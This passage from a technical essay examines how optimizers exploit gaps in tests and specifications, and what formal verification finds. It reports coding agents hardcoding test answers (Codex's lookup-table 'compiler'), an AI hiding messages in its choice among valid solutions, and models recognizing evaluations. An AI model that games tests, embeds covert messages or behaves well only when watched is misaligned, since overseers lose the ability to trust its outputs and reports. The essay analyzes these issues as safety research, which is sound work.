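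Neth concludes that the harm depends on where the world starts and how low the omitted features can go. For the cart, the omitted feature is the distance between the load and the shelf, which can shrink until they touch. If the load were too short to reach the shelf, the same optimization would do no damage. A constraint sets a lower limit on the features it covers, and the clearance rule does this for the front of the cart but not for the load.

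### Unhackable proxies

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when it is safe to optimize an imperfect reward. They call a true reward and its proxy a hackable pair if the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that improves the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

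"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates hackability with a robot that cleans a three-room house whose owner values each room equally. Rewarding the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

Their main theorem shows that unhackable proxies are very rare. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Under these conditions, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

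A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. If the set of policies contains an open set, two policies in it differ by such a change. The same is true of the policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, because that set also contains an open set.

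The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds to their theorem the missing condition that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on a single line. Developers may still have chosen a different proxy that can be hacked.

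The theorem does not apply directly to pass/fail constraints, which Skalse and colleagues mention as one possible alternative to optimizing a reward. Suppose the developers adopt a stricter rule that every part of the cart and its load must stay half a meter from the shelf. One policy breaks this rule in 1% of runs and hits the shelf each time. Another breaks it in 2% of runs, but only by passing at 40 centimeters, and never hits anything. A reward that penalizes violations ranks the first policy higher although the second is safer, so this reward and the true reward form a hackable pair. Yet a policy proved never to break the rule will never hit the shelf. The rule is therefore safe if the developers require zero violations, but not if they only reward policies for having fewer. Allowing violations in up to 1% of runs would also be unsafe, because the policy that hits the shelf would pass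 and the harmless one would fail.

The theorem is more relevant to the reward that developers optimize within a constraint. Removing the forbidden actions leaves a smaller environment, where the theorem still applies if the policy can choose any mixture of the remaining actions. If what the developers really want can also be written as a reward, speed and that reward almost always form a hackable pair.

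Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking in practice. Their definition counts any reversal, no matter how small it is or how unlikely an optimizer is to encounter it. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts as hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to the argument about S and T, which also concerns the policy the optimizer finally selects.

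### Can developers write a good enough specification?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the guaranteed-safe framework, doubts that developers can write specifications that capture what they mean by safety. Dickson's essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is one of the two critiques that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the most attention. Dickson accepts that AI will probably help people prove theorems, but argues that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, when people write the model and the specification. One of Dickson's examples is a chatbot proven never to misinform anyone. To prove this, somebody would first have to define misinformation. Requiring the chatbot to state only truths would not be enough, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context.

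Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this, including that a specification may need to be highly accurate because of Goodhart's law. In their chatbot example, whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Learning the specification from human behavior is also difficult because most kinds of data fit several different reward functions, no matter how much data developers collect.

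Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers to train the system on a reward, but it does not answer someone who prefers to have people watch the rollouts.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts the critics' point that natural language, the domain of chatbots, is too open for this approach, and recommends the approach for problems such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. The harder question is whether specifications are reliable in these narrower domains.

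Even a small specification can go wrong. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot that must keep returning to two opposite corners of a six-cell maze. A second robot could block its way forever, so the designers assume that the second robot will keep returning to the other two corners. The specification then requires the first robot to keep visiting its corners only if the second robot keeps visiting its own.

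A standard tool for generating provably correct strategies produced one that exploits a loophole. When the other robot moves away, the first robot drives into one of the other robot's corners and stays there forever. The other robot can then no longer visit both of its corners, which makes the condition false, so the first robot meets the specification without doing its job. Majumdar and colleagues report that such tools regularly produce strategies like this.

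They solve this by requiring that the other robot always be able to reach its corners. The new algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as the old one's. But the designers could add this requirement only because they understood the loophole, and a different flaw would have needed a different fix.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that a series of such repairs may never end. When designers forbid one bad strategy, a system that searches for ways to achieve its goal is likely to find a similar strategy that the new rule does not cover. The argument assumes the domain is too complicated for the designers to list all the similar strategies, and that they cannot state exactly what they value. It does not apply to tic-tac-toe, where somebody can check every square. The page recommends listing what a system may do instead of trying to list everything it may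 not do.

### Conservative rules about states

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly recommends that developers specify which states the system may enter and treat performance as a separate requirement, so that they do not have to write down everything people care about. For the cart, they could draw a box large enough to contain the cart and its load during any turn, and require that nothing else ever be inside it.

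Dalrymple and colleagues call such a rule conservative if meeting it is sufficient but not necessary for safety. A successful rule of this kind answers the argument about S and T, because every policy in S is then safe, so the optimizer cannot choose an unsafe one under any reward.

A conservative rule also forbids some safe and useful behavior. If the box is three meters wide and the aisle is two and a half, the cart cannot use the aisle, even if a careful driver could. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives an example from biology. Developers could forbid the production of any virus with a protein that might help it enter human cells. They would not have to predict the course of a disease, but they would rule out some helpful gene therapies.

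Developers also need to know that the rule is sufficient, since it protects only against the kinds of harm its designers considered. The box, for example, prevents collisions but not dropped loads.

### Recoverability by a backup controller

Another proposal is to check that a backup controller could always bring the system to safety. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that requires no prior proof about either controller.

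At each step, the main controller proposes a command. The backup controller extends it into a plan that ends in a safe state, such as a car stopped at the side of the road. A separate program checks that the plan would keep the system in permitted states forever, under every disturbance in the model. If the plan passes, the system carries out its first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system follows the last plan that passed. As long as the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one to follow, whatever the two controllers propose.

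Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. When fifteen aircraft crossed a circle, the networks alone caused a collision. With the checks, all the aircraft crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

This approach lets developers use a policy too complicated to verify in advance, but they need an accurate model, enough computing power to check plans while the system is running, and a fallback that stays safe indefinitely. For a cart, the fallback can be stopping. Since airplanes can't stop in flight, Mehmood and colleagues suggest having them fly in circles that do not intersect.

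*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* presents recoverability as a way to avoid specifying a complete notion of safety. This is partly true, because the designers can concentrate on a few states in which the system can safely wait. But they still have to define the permitted states. If they measure clearance from the front of the cart, the checking program will treat a cart as safe even when its load is pressed against the shelf, and it will approve the sharp turn.

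### Searching for surprising consequences

Developers can also look for mistakes in a specification before optimizing anything against it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticize draft specifications and to find cases where two drafts disagree. If one draft measures clearance from the front of the cart and another from every part of the cart and load, a search for disagreements would soon find the sharp turn. The developers could then correct the rule, and the correction would apply to every proof they later attempt.

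Such a search can miss problems, just as a search for failures in a policy can. Comparing drafts helps only if at least one handles the problem correctly, and a tool that looks for surprises has to predict what people would find surprising. People then have to judge each case, which takes time. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also warns against automating the whole process, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could introduce errors. It recommends narrow AI tools that assist human experts.

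Neth considers stopping optimization when things start to get worse and then improving the proxy. This can limit the damage even if nobody knows exactly what the proxy left out. But somebody has to notice the decline, which may come long after its cause.

### Requiring a unique solution

The last reply concerns an AI that deliberately exploits its freedom to choose. Suppose developers ask a powerful AI for a cart policy and accept any policy with a valid proof. The AI could pick one that causes harm the specification omits, or one that contains a hidden message. With 2^1,000,000 policies in S, its choice can carry a million bits, enough for a message of about 20,000 words.

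*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the solution is both correct and unique. The AI can then only give the single correct answer or decline to answer, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, developers can limit the entropy of the choice, which measures how much freedom the AI has. A limit of ten bits would let it choose freely among about 1,000 solutions.

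Proving that a solution is unique can be much harder than proving that it works, because the proof has to rule out every alternative. Many practical problems also have several good solutions, so developers would need extra rules to single one out.

Uniqueness also does not correct a flawed specification. If the developers ask for the fastest policy that keeps the front of the cart clear, only one policy qualifies, and it hits the shelf on every run. With no other policy to choose, the AI can neither add further harm nor avoid this one. If the specification also required the load to stay clear, the only policy left would be the one that turns wide from every start.

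## Whether optimizers reach the untested states in practice

A policy can fail in untested states because it never learned what to do there, which is a failure to generalize, or because failing there raises its score and the optimizer selected for it, which is active exploitation. The warehouse cart fails to generalize if its developers measure speed only from the tested starts, but it exploits the gap in the tests if they measure speed from every start. It matters which of the two an experiment has found, because more varied training often fixes a failure to generalize, while a stronger optimizer tends to make exploitation worse.

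### Program repair and penetration testing

Some early evidence comes from automated program repair, in which software edits a faulty program until it passes a suite of tests. Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard (2015) examined patches from these systems and found that many of those that passed the tests were wrong. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, recall that GenProg, one of the best-known repair systems, was given a sorting task and produced a program that returned an empty list. The program passed because the tests checked only that the output was in order. Testing it on more inputs would not have exposed the fault, since an empty list is always in order.

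In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) ran a cleaner experiment on untested situations. Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a computer network by attacking it with the owner's permission. In the simulation, an agent has to take full control of two sensitive machines, each worth 100 points, in a network of five to eight machines. It loses one point for each scan and three for each attempted attack. Simon and colleagues trained five agents on four fixed networks, one of each size, and another five on networks newly generated for every episode.

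The agents trained on four fixed networks earned an average reward of 195 on those networks, but their reward collapsed on 100 new ones. The agents with varied training earned 167 on both familiar and new networks. Simon and colleagues attribute the collapse to memorization. In a fixed network, the same scan always gives the same result, so an agent can memorize a sequence of actions instead of learning to use what it discovers. Memorization probably also explains part of these agents' higher score on the familiar networks, because an agent that already knows a network can skip scans and avoid attacks that will not work.

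This is a failure to generalize. Memorizing helped the agents on the four training networks, but they gained nothing from doing badly on the others. Training on varied networks fixed the problem because the researchers had a program that could generate as many as they needed.

### Coding agents and held-out tests

Coding agents are language models that write software, run tests on it and revise it. The agent's program corresponds to the policy, and the tests the agent can see correspond to the fixed suite.

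*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents thirty tasks, from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The visible tests check each feature separately. Held-out tests, which the agents never see, combine the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The written specification requires these combinations, and the reference solution passes every test.

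The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs did far worse on the held-out ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by 27 or 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst-case gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so it only roughly predicts the gap for any particular task. More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the best had one.

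In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex was asked to write a C compiler and clearly exploited the visible tests. It ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Codex had earlier written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent favored the candidate with the best visible score, so it chose the table over the genuine compiler.

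Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues define the whole gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, but they acknowledge that failures like this one arise without deliberate gaming. Most such failures look more like poor generalization. The held-out tests are also harder than the visible ones, so a conscientious programmer who made ordinary mistakes would have a gap too.

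Adding visible tests of feature combinations had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task but rose by 25 points for the C compiler.

More optimization did not close the gap either. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of code for graphics processors. They could measure how fast each piece ran by itself, but the goal was to speed up the training of a whole neural network. The share of tasks in which the code ran faster by itself without speeding up training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8% after 100. Some of those changes may have been genuine improvements too small to affect the whole training run. But the increase is what one would expect if agents find the easy, genuine improvements first and more ways to exploit the measurement later.

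Gabor and colleagues chose their held-out tests at random from the same set as the visible ones, so the held-out tests were closer to fresh tests. Their benchmark has 154 difficult programming-contest problems, and the agent can read and edit the file of visible tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hardcoded answers to the tests once, Anthropic's Claude Code did so three times, and Google's Gemini CLI never did. On the other nine problems, the tests contradicted the problem statement or rejected some correct answers. There, Codex hardcoded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

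Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the contrast suggests that these agents cheated mainly when they had no honest way to pass. The agents ran on models from 2025. Gabor and colleagues also tested newer models in a different setup and found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones exploited the tests less. They could not rule out that the more capable models would exploit tests on harder problems instead.

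The held-out tests added little to what another language model found by reading the submitted programs. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a shortcut that passed both the visible and held-out tests without solving the general problem. The held-out tests also flagged a few programs that did attempt a general solution but were too slow or missed an unusual case. Each problem had at most ten held-out tests, and a program that passes ten random tests could still have a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

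### Planners and tested world models

The clearest evidence of an optimizer steering into untested states comes from Aguilar Martín's two 2026 papers. They test a world model rather than a policy. The model is a program for a game or a simulated machine, and it passes if it agrees with the true rules throughout a set of random runs. A planner then uses the program to simulate many possible futures and takes the action that leads to the best one.

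The arithmetic for testing policies carries over because it depends only on how often a test meets the fault. If a random run exposes the fault with probability *r*, *N* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*, whether the fault is a wrong prediction or an unsafe action. The density ratio carries over too, with the planner's runs in place of deployment. The expected harm from relying on the tests is

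expected harm = cost of the fault × (1 − *r*)^*N*,

where the cost is how much worse the planner does with the faulty program than with the true rules.

But the planner in these experiments can only choose which states to enter and can't change the program, whereas an optimizer that trains a policy can adapt the policy to the tests. The experiments can therefore show that an optimizer heads for untested states, but not that it would adapt a policy so that its failures fall in those states.

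### The omitted tiebreak

The game with the omitted tiebreak is a kind of chess on a five-by-five board. Each side has a general, and capturing the other side's general wins. If both generals survive for 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Random players usually lose a general long before that. In one comparison, 43% of games between planners lasted 100 moves, but only 3% of random games did. The estimate that the tiebreak decides about half of competent games therefore seems a little high, but the share is still far above the 2.5% for random games.

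A set of 40 random games misses the tiebreak about 36% of the time. Aguilar Martín compared two handwritten programs that differed only in this rule, and the planner without it scored about 9 percentage points lower. Multiplying the miss rate by this drop gives an expected loss of about 3 percentage points.

The loss was larger when a language model wrote the program from the incomplete rules. In twenty attempts, nine programs passed the tests, all from samples in which the tiebreak never occurred. With these programs, the planner scored 34.5% against an opponent that had the true rules, where an even match would give about 50%. The tests caught the fault whenever the sample included the tiebreak, and they would have been easy to improve, since 200 random games would miss the tiebreak only 0.6% of the time.

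### The Beacon game

Running more random tests is a much less practical answer in Beacon, a game Aguilar Martín designed for this purpose. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. For eight rounds, each player chooses between two moves, one of which loses immediately. The safe move depends on the player's own type, so someone who knows the rules always survives, and each safe move reveals the player's type to the opponent. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, and the better guess wins.

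Competent players always reach the final round, but two random players both reach it in only one game out of 65,536, because each survives all eight rounds with probability 1/256.

Aguilar Martín built a faulty model that was correct everywhere except in the final round, where it reversed the opponent's type. A set of 2,000 random games has a 97% chance of never reaching that round, which is how the faulty model passed all 8,156 comparisons in the test described earlier. A planner that used the faulty model then lost all 1,200 games against a planner with the correct model. When both planners had the correct model, every game was a draw.

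The statistical bound from the random games was still correct. After 2,000 games without a fault, the developers could say with 95% confidence that a random game had at most a 0.0015 chance of exposing one, and the true chance was about 0.000015. But competent players reach the final round 65,536 times as often as random players. Multiplying 0.0015 by that ratio gives a limit far above 1, so the bound does not limit the chance that a competent player exposes a fault. The developers would need about 196,000 random games for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

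One game played by a trusted planner was as effective as those 196,000. When Aguilar Martín substituted it for one of the 2,000 random games, it reached the final round and produced four mismatches in 8,190 comparisons.

A single guided test was enough only because every competent game passes through the faulty round. If a fault appeared in half of competent games, one such test would miss it half the time and five would miss it about 3% of the time. If a fraction λ of the *N* test games comes from a trusted planner and no test game shows a fault, then with confidence 1 − δ, the chance that this planner meets a fault is at most ln(1/δ)/(λ*N*). If half of 2,000 games are guided, the limit is 0.003 at 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only planners that play like the trusted one, so a different optimizer could still find a fault elsewhere.

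Aguilar Martín also tried searching the deepest positions first and found the fault after examining 17. The search was quick because every wrong move in Beacon ends the game, leaving only one path to follow. In most games the number of paths grows exponentially.

### The missing wall

Aguilar Martín's second paper uses simulated machines instead of games. In the main experiment, which uses a simulated cart, the planner's model is exact except that it leaves out the wall in front of the larger reward. Moving the wall farther from the start makes random runs less likely to touch it.

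| Position of the wall | Random runs that touch it | Chance that 40 random runs all miss it | Planner's runs that hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | less than 0.001% | 100% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 100% |

The last column stays the same because the planner heads for the reward behind the wall in every run. Once the cart reaches the wall, the model still predicts open space beyond it, so the planner keeps choosing the same plan until the run ends. With the wall at position 8, the planner earned an average return of 0.02. The same planner with a correct model went left to the smaller reward and earned 17.77.

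The planner is actively exploiting an error in its model, though this also harms its own performance. An optimizer tends to choose actions whose reward its model overestimates, and this planner would have chosen differently if its model had been right. Similar experiments with a pendulum that hits a stop, and with a vehicle that gets stuck in two circular patches, gave much the same result.

When a language model wrote the cart's program from incomplete rules, the outcome again depended on which runs were sampled. Twenty sets of random runs missed a wall at position 8. For each set, the resulting program had no wall, passed its tests and trapped the planner.

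An example of the failure was sometimes enough for a model to correct it. When the sample contained one, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models wrote the exact missing rule for the wall and the pendulum's stop in 105 of 111 attempts. None of 156 attempts, including some by a model from another family, recovered the rule for barriers that covered a two-dimensional region, such as a disc or a square. The program most often contained a simple straight boundary instead. Adding failures to a test suite can therefore fix the whole fault or only the observed cases, depending on how hard the rule is to infer.

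### The localization budget

The tests could miss the wall because the model's error was both large and confined to a small region. Smoothness limits how large an error confined to a small region can be, and Aguilar Martín calls this limit a localization budget.

Suppose two functions each change by at most *L* when their input moves by one unit. The difference between them can then change by at most 2*L* per unit. If they differ by η at some point, they must still differ by more than a smaller amount ε everywhere within a distance of (η − ε)/(2*L*). When distance means the largest change in any one input, these points form a cube with sides of length (η − ε)/*L*. With *k* inputs,

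volume of the region where they disagree ≥ ((η − ε)/*L*)^*k*.

The edge of the allowed input range may cut off part of the cube. If the range is a box and the cube is small compared with it, at least half of the cube's width remains in each direction.

The cart's model has three inputs: position, speed and action. Omitting the wall causes an error of up to 4.2, and the tests tolerate errors of 0.01. If neither the model nor the true dynamics changed by more than *L* = 5.77 per unit, an error that large would spread over a volume of at least 0.38, away from the edges. To confine it to a volume of 0.001, *L* would have to be about 42. This limit doesn't apply to the real wall, because the cart's speed drops to zero the moment it touches the wall, and no finite *L* allows a sudden jump.

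Using this kind of argument, Aguilar Martín calculated that 40 random runs rule out, with high probability, an error as large as the wall's in the regions they sample well, provided *L* is at most 5.77. But only 1.9% of the exploited planner's queries fell in those regions.

For comparison, Aguilar Martín replaced the wall with a smooth zone of extra drag in the same place and again left it out of the model. About 18% of random runs exposed this error, compared with 13.5% for the wall, but it did much less harm. With moderate drag, omitting the zone did not hurt the planner's performance. With twice as much drag, omitting it improved performance, because the planner whose model included the drag often stopped pursuing the larger reward too soon.

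The same reasoning applies to a policy. Suppose the warehouse cart's starts form a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 positions, and its neural network outputs a number for each. The cart cuts the corner if the number is above 0.5. If the output is 0 at every tested start and changes by at most 0.1 between neighboring positions, including diagonal ones, it cannot exceed 0.5 within five positions of a tested start. When the 10,000 tests are ten positions apart in each direction, every position is that close to a test, so the tests prove that the policy never cuts the corner. The memorizing policy needs a network whose output can jump by more than 0.5 between neighboring positions.

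This works well for two inputs but badly for many, because covering ten inputs at the same spacing would take 10^20 tests. The developers would also have to establish how steeply the network's output can change, which they cannot do by running it on a sample of inputs.

### Cases without a gap

In many of Aguilar Martín's experiments, including those on small games with complete written rules, passing random tests was a good sign that a program matched the true rules. Tic-tac-toe was small enough to check completely. A program that had passed the random tests matched the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions, except in its list of legal moves after the game had ended, which a planner never uses.

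Even deliberate attempts to create a gap often failed. Aguilar Martín added five different rules to Connect Four, looking for one that random players would seldom trigger but skilled players would exploit. Every rule that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games, so the chance that such a rule would decide none of 40 random games is less than 1%.

A simplified poker game had no gap for a different reason. Its longest sequences of play come from repeated raising, which random players do more than good ones. Random play had reached all 1,259 situations recorded in the planner's games. The danger therefore depends on whether skilled play leads towards the rarely tested states or away from them. In the chess-like game and Beacon, skilled players survive longer, so they reach late positions that random players almost never see.

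The type of optimizer also matters. A second planner, with a different search method, lost almost nothing when its model left out the wall, the stop or the patches. It seldom simulated crossing them, so it seldom encountered the error. Two planners that differ only in their models and start with the same random numbers act identically until one queries its model where the two models differ. The average loss, as a share of the possible range of returns, therefore cannot exceed the probability of such a query. But a planner that fails to find rewards that exist only in its model may also miss real ones, so limited search is not a dependable safeguard.

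Aguilar Martín also modified the first planner so that it stopped relying on its model near any place where a prediction had failed. For the wall and the stop, one collision was enough to keep the planner from getting trapped. The method worked less well with the circular patches, failing in 7 of 20 runs in the hardest setting. A deployed system can use this method only if it can survive the first failure.

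Studies of machine learning benchmarks provide different evidence against the most pessimistic view of fixed test suites. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images for a test that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reusing the old ones had not caused the drop. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared scores on reused and fresh data in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

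These results fit the earlier point that reuse does less damage when analysts see only overall scores, but an optimizer that trains on the suite is not limited to those scores. The benchmark studies also measure average accuracy, which could stay high even if a classifier had a few rare and dangerous failures. A classifier also earns no reward for mislabeling an untested image, whereas the cart gains speed whenever it cuts a corner.

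*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish evaluations from ordinary use much better than chance. A model would need this ability to behave well only during tests.

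## Whether proofs can be obtained, and what they find that tests missed

A failed proof can be informative, because the verifier may return a state from which the policy breaks the specification. Researchers have tried to verify several learned policies that performed well in simulation, and many of those policies turned out to be unsafe. All the policies they examined were small networks, and it is much less certain that anyone can verify large ones.

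### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X warning system. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, including the distance to an intruder and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

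Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove properties of these networks. Each contains 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we know which case applies to each unit, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations. The Reluplex algorithm avoids checking most of them by starting with a trial solution that may break some units' rules and repairing it step by step. It considers a unit's two cases separately only after repairing that unit five times. Settling about 10% of the units this way often left only one possible case for each of the others.

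The team ran 171 checks on ten properties, checking some properties on a single network and others on many. Of these checks, 130 ended in a proof and 36 in a counterexample, while 5 ran out of time. The completed checks took about ten days of computation. Two of the properties forbid a "clear of conflict" advisory when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks checked, taking an average of 11 minutes per network for one and 5 minutes for the other.

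In 35 of the 36 counterexamples, a network ranked "clear of conflict" as the worst advisory even though the intruder was distant and slow. Katz and colleagues describe this as acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The other counterexample was a real disagreement between a network and the table, but simulations had already revealed it. These checks therefore found little that tests had missed, but they also proved properties that no number of simulations could have established.

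### The same networks in closed loop

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output of a network, so none of them states that the aircraft will avoid each other. Whether they collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed this whole loop of advisories and responses. They made favorable assumptions, namely that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the other aircraft follows every advisory immediately.

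They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of possible inputs. They then divided all the collision states into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each group, one second at a time, running the networks to see which earlier states could lead there. If the search reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it had found a complete path to a collision.

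It usually found one in less than a minute, and the collision also happened when Bak and Tran replayed the encounter without rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

For comparison, they ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the number of encounters engineers had previously used to evaluate the system. When the two aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million runs, so a single batch had about a 93% chance of containing none. Across 150 million of these runs, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second before the encounter, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

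Bak and Tran also proved the system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof applies only if the system also rounds its inputs in flight. It also depends on the favorable assumptions, which matter more for proofs than for counterexamples. A collision with a straight-flying intruder can still happen in a model where intruders may turn, but a proof for straight-flying intruders does not cover those that turn.

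The networks learned to copy a table, so nothing rewarded them for failing where simulations were sparse. The collisions are evidence that proof can find rare failures, but they don't show an optimizer exploiting a gap in the tests.

### Robot navigation

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studies policies trained by reinforcement learning to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map. Each network has nine inputs, seven of them distance readings from laser sensors, and two hidden layers of 16 units. It chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The researchers trained policies with three standard algorithms and kept 780 that had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes.

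They checked six properties. Three forbid the robot from driving into an obstacle straight ahead or slightly to one side when it could turn towards open space. The other three forbid it from turning on the spot forever, either alternating left and right or making full circles in one direction. A full circle takes twelve 30-degree turns, so a single verifier query has to cover twelve successive uses of the network.

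Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The team reproduced failures on a physical robot. Collision queries usually took seconds and alternating loops took minutes, but full circles usually took hours. About 29% of the full-circle queries reached the 12-hour limit without an answer, even though the networks had only 32 hidden units.

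Amir and colleagues also tried a faster search that uses the network's gradients to move towards a violation. It found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier found, so it missed about a third of them.

These numbers do not measure how often the robots would fail. A violation means that some combination of sensor readings leads to a collision or loop, and that combination may be rare. The selection rule also allowed policies that failed in up to 4% of training episodes. Training penalized collisions, so the violations look like failures to generalize.

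Developers also need to repeat a proof after further training. For one of the three algorithms, the study found 21 cases in which a policy satisfied a full-circle property but a later version of it did not. The proof did not measure usefulness. One of the two policies that passed all six checks needed twice as much free space as the other before it would move forward.

### A simulated highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reports a similar result for a network trained to drive on a simulated highway. The verifier returned 14,917 regions of inputs in which the network could choose an unsafe action. The researchers sampled from those regions, made the car in front brake hard, and obtained 3,593 crashes.

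In the training simulator, cars in front very rarely braked, and brakes were assumed to always work at full power. The formal model allowed weaker braking. The verifier therefore found some of the failures because its model was more demanding than the simulator, and tests in which more of the cars in front braked would probably have found many of the crashes too.

Teuber and colleagues tested their method on two cruise-control networks, one with two layers of 64 units and one with four. Checks took between 47 and 300 seconds. The researchers found the larger network unsafe and obtained a complete description of the inputs that led it to choose unsafe actions. A developer could use this description to retrain the network, and would not have to repeat the proof about the car's motion.

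### The size of network that tools can check

Verification has become much faster since 2017. An annual competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks but now allows only 116 seconds per check. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

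The leading tools calculate a range for each value in the network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of how these ranges can become too wide. Suppose *x* and *y* both lie between −1 and 1, and one layer calculates *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the result is 2*x*, which also lies between −2 and 2. But a tool that tracks only the two ranges calculates a range of −4 to 4 for the sum. Better tools also track how each value depends on the inputs. If the ranges are still too wide to prove the property, they split the problem into smaller parts and repeat the calculation on each.

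The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. Its size is a poor guide to what a tool could prove about a policy, because the properties to be proved are local. For a given photograph, the tool has to show that small changes to some of the pixels will not change the label. Within that small range of changes, many of the network's units cannot switch between their two cases.

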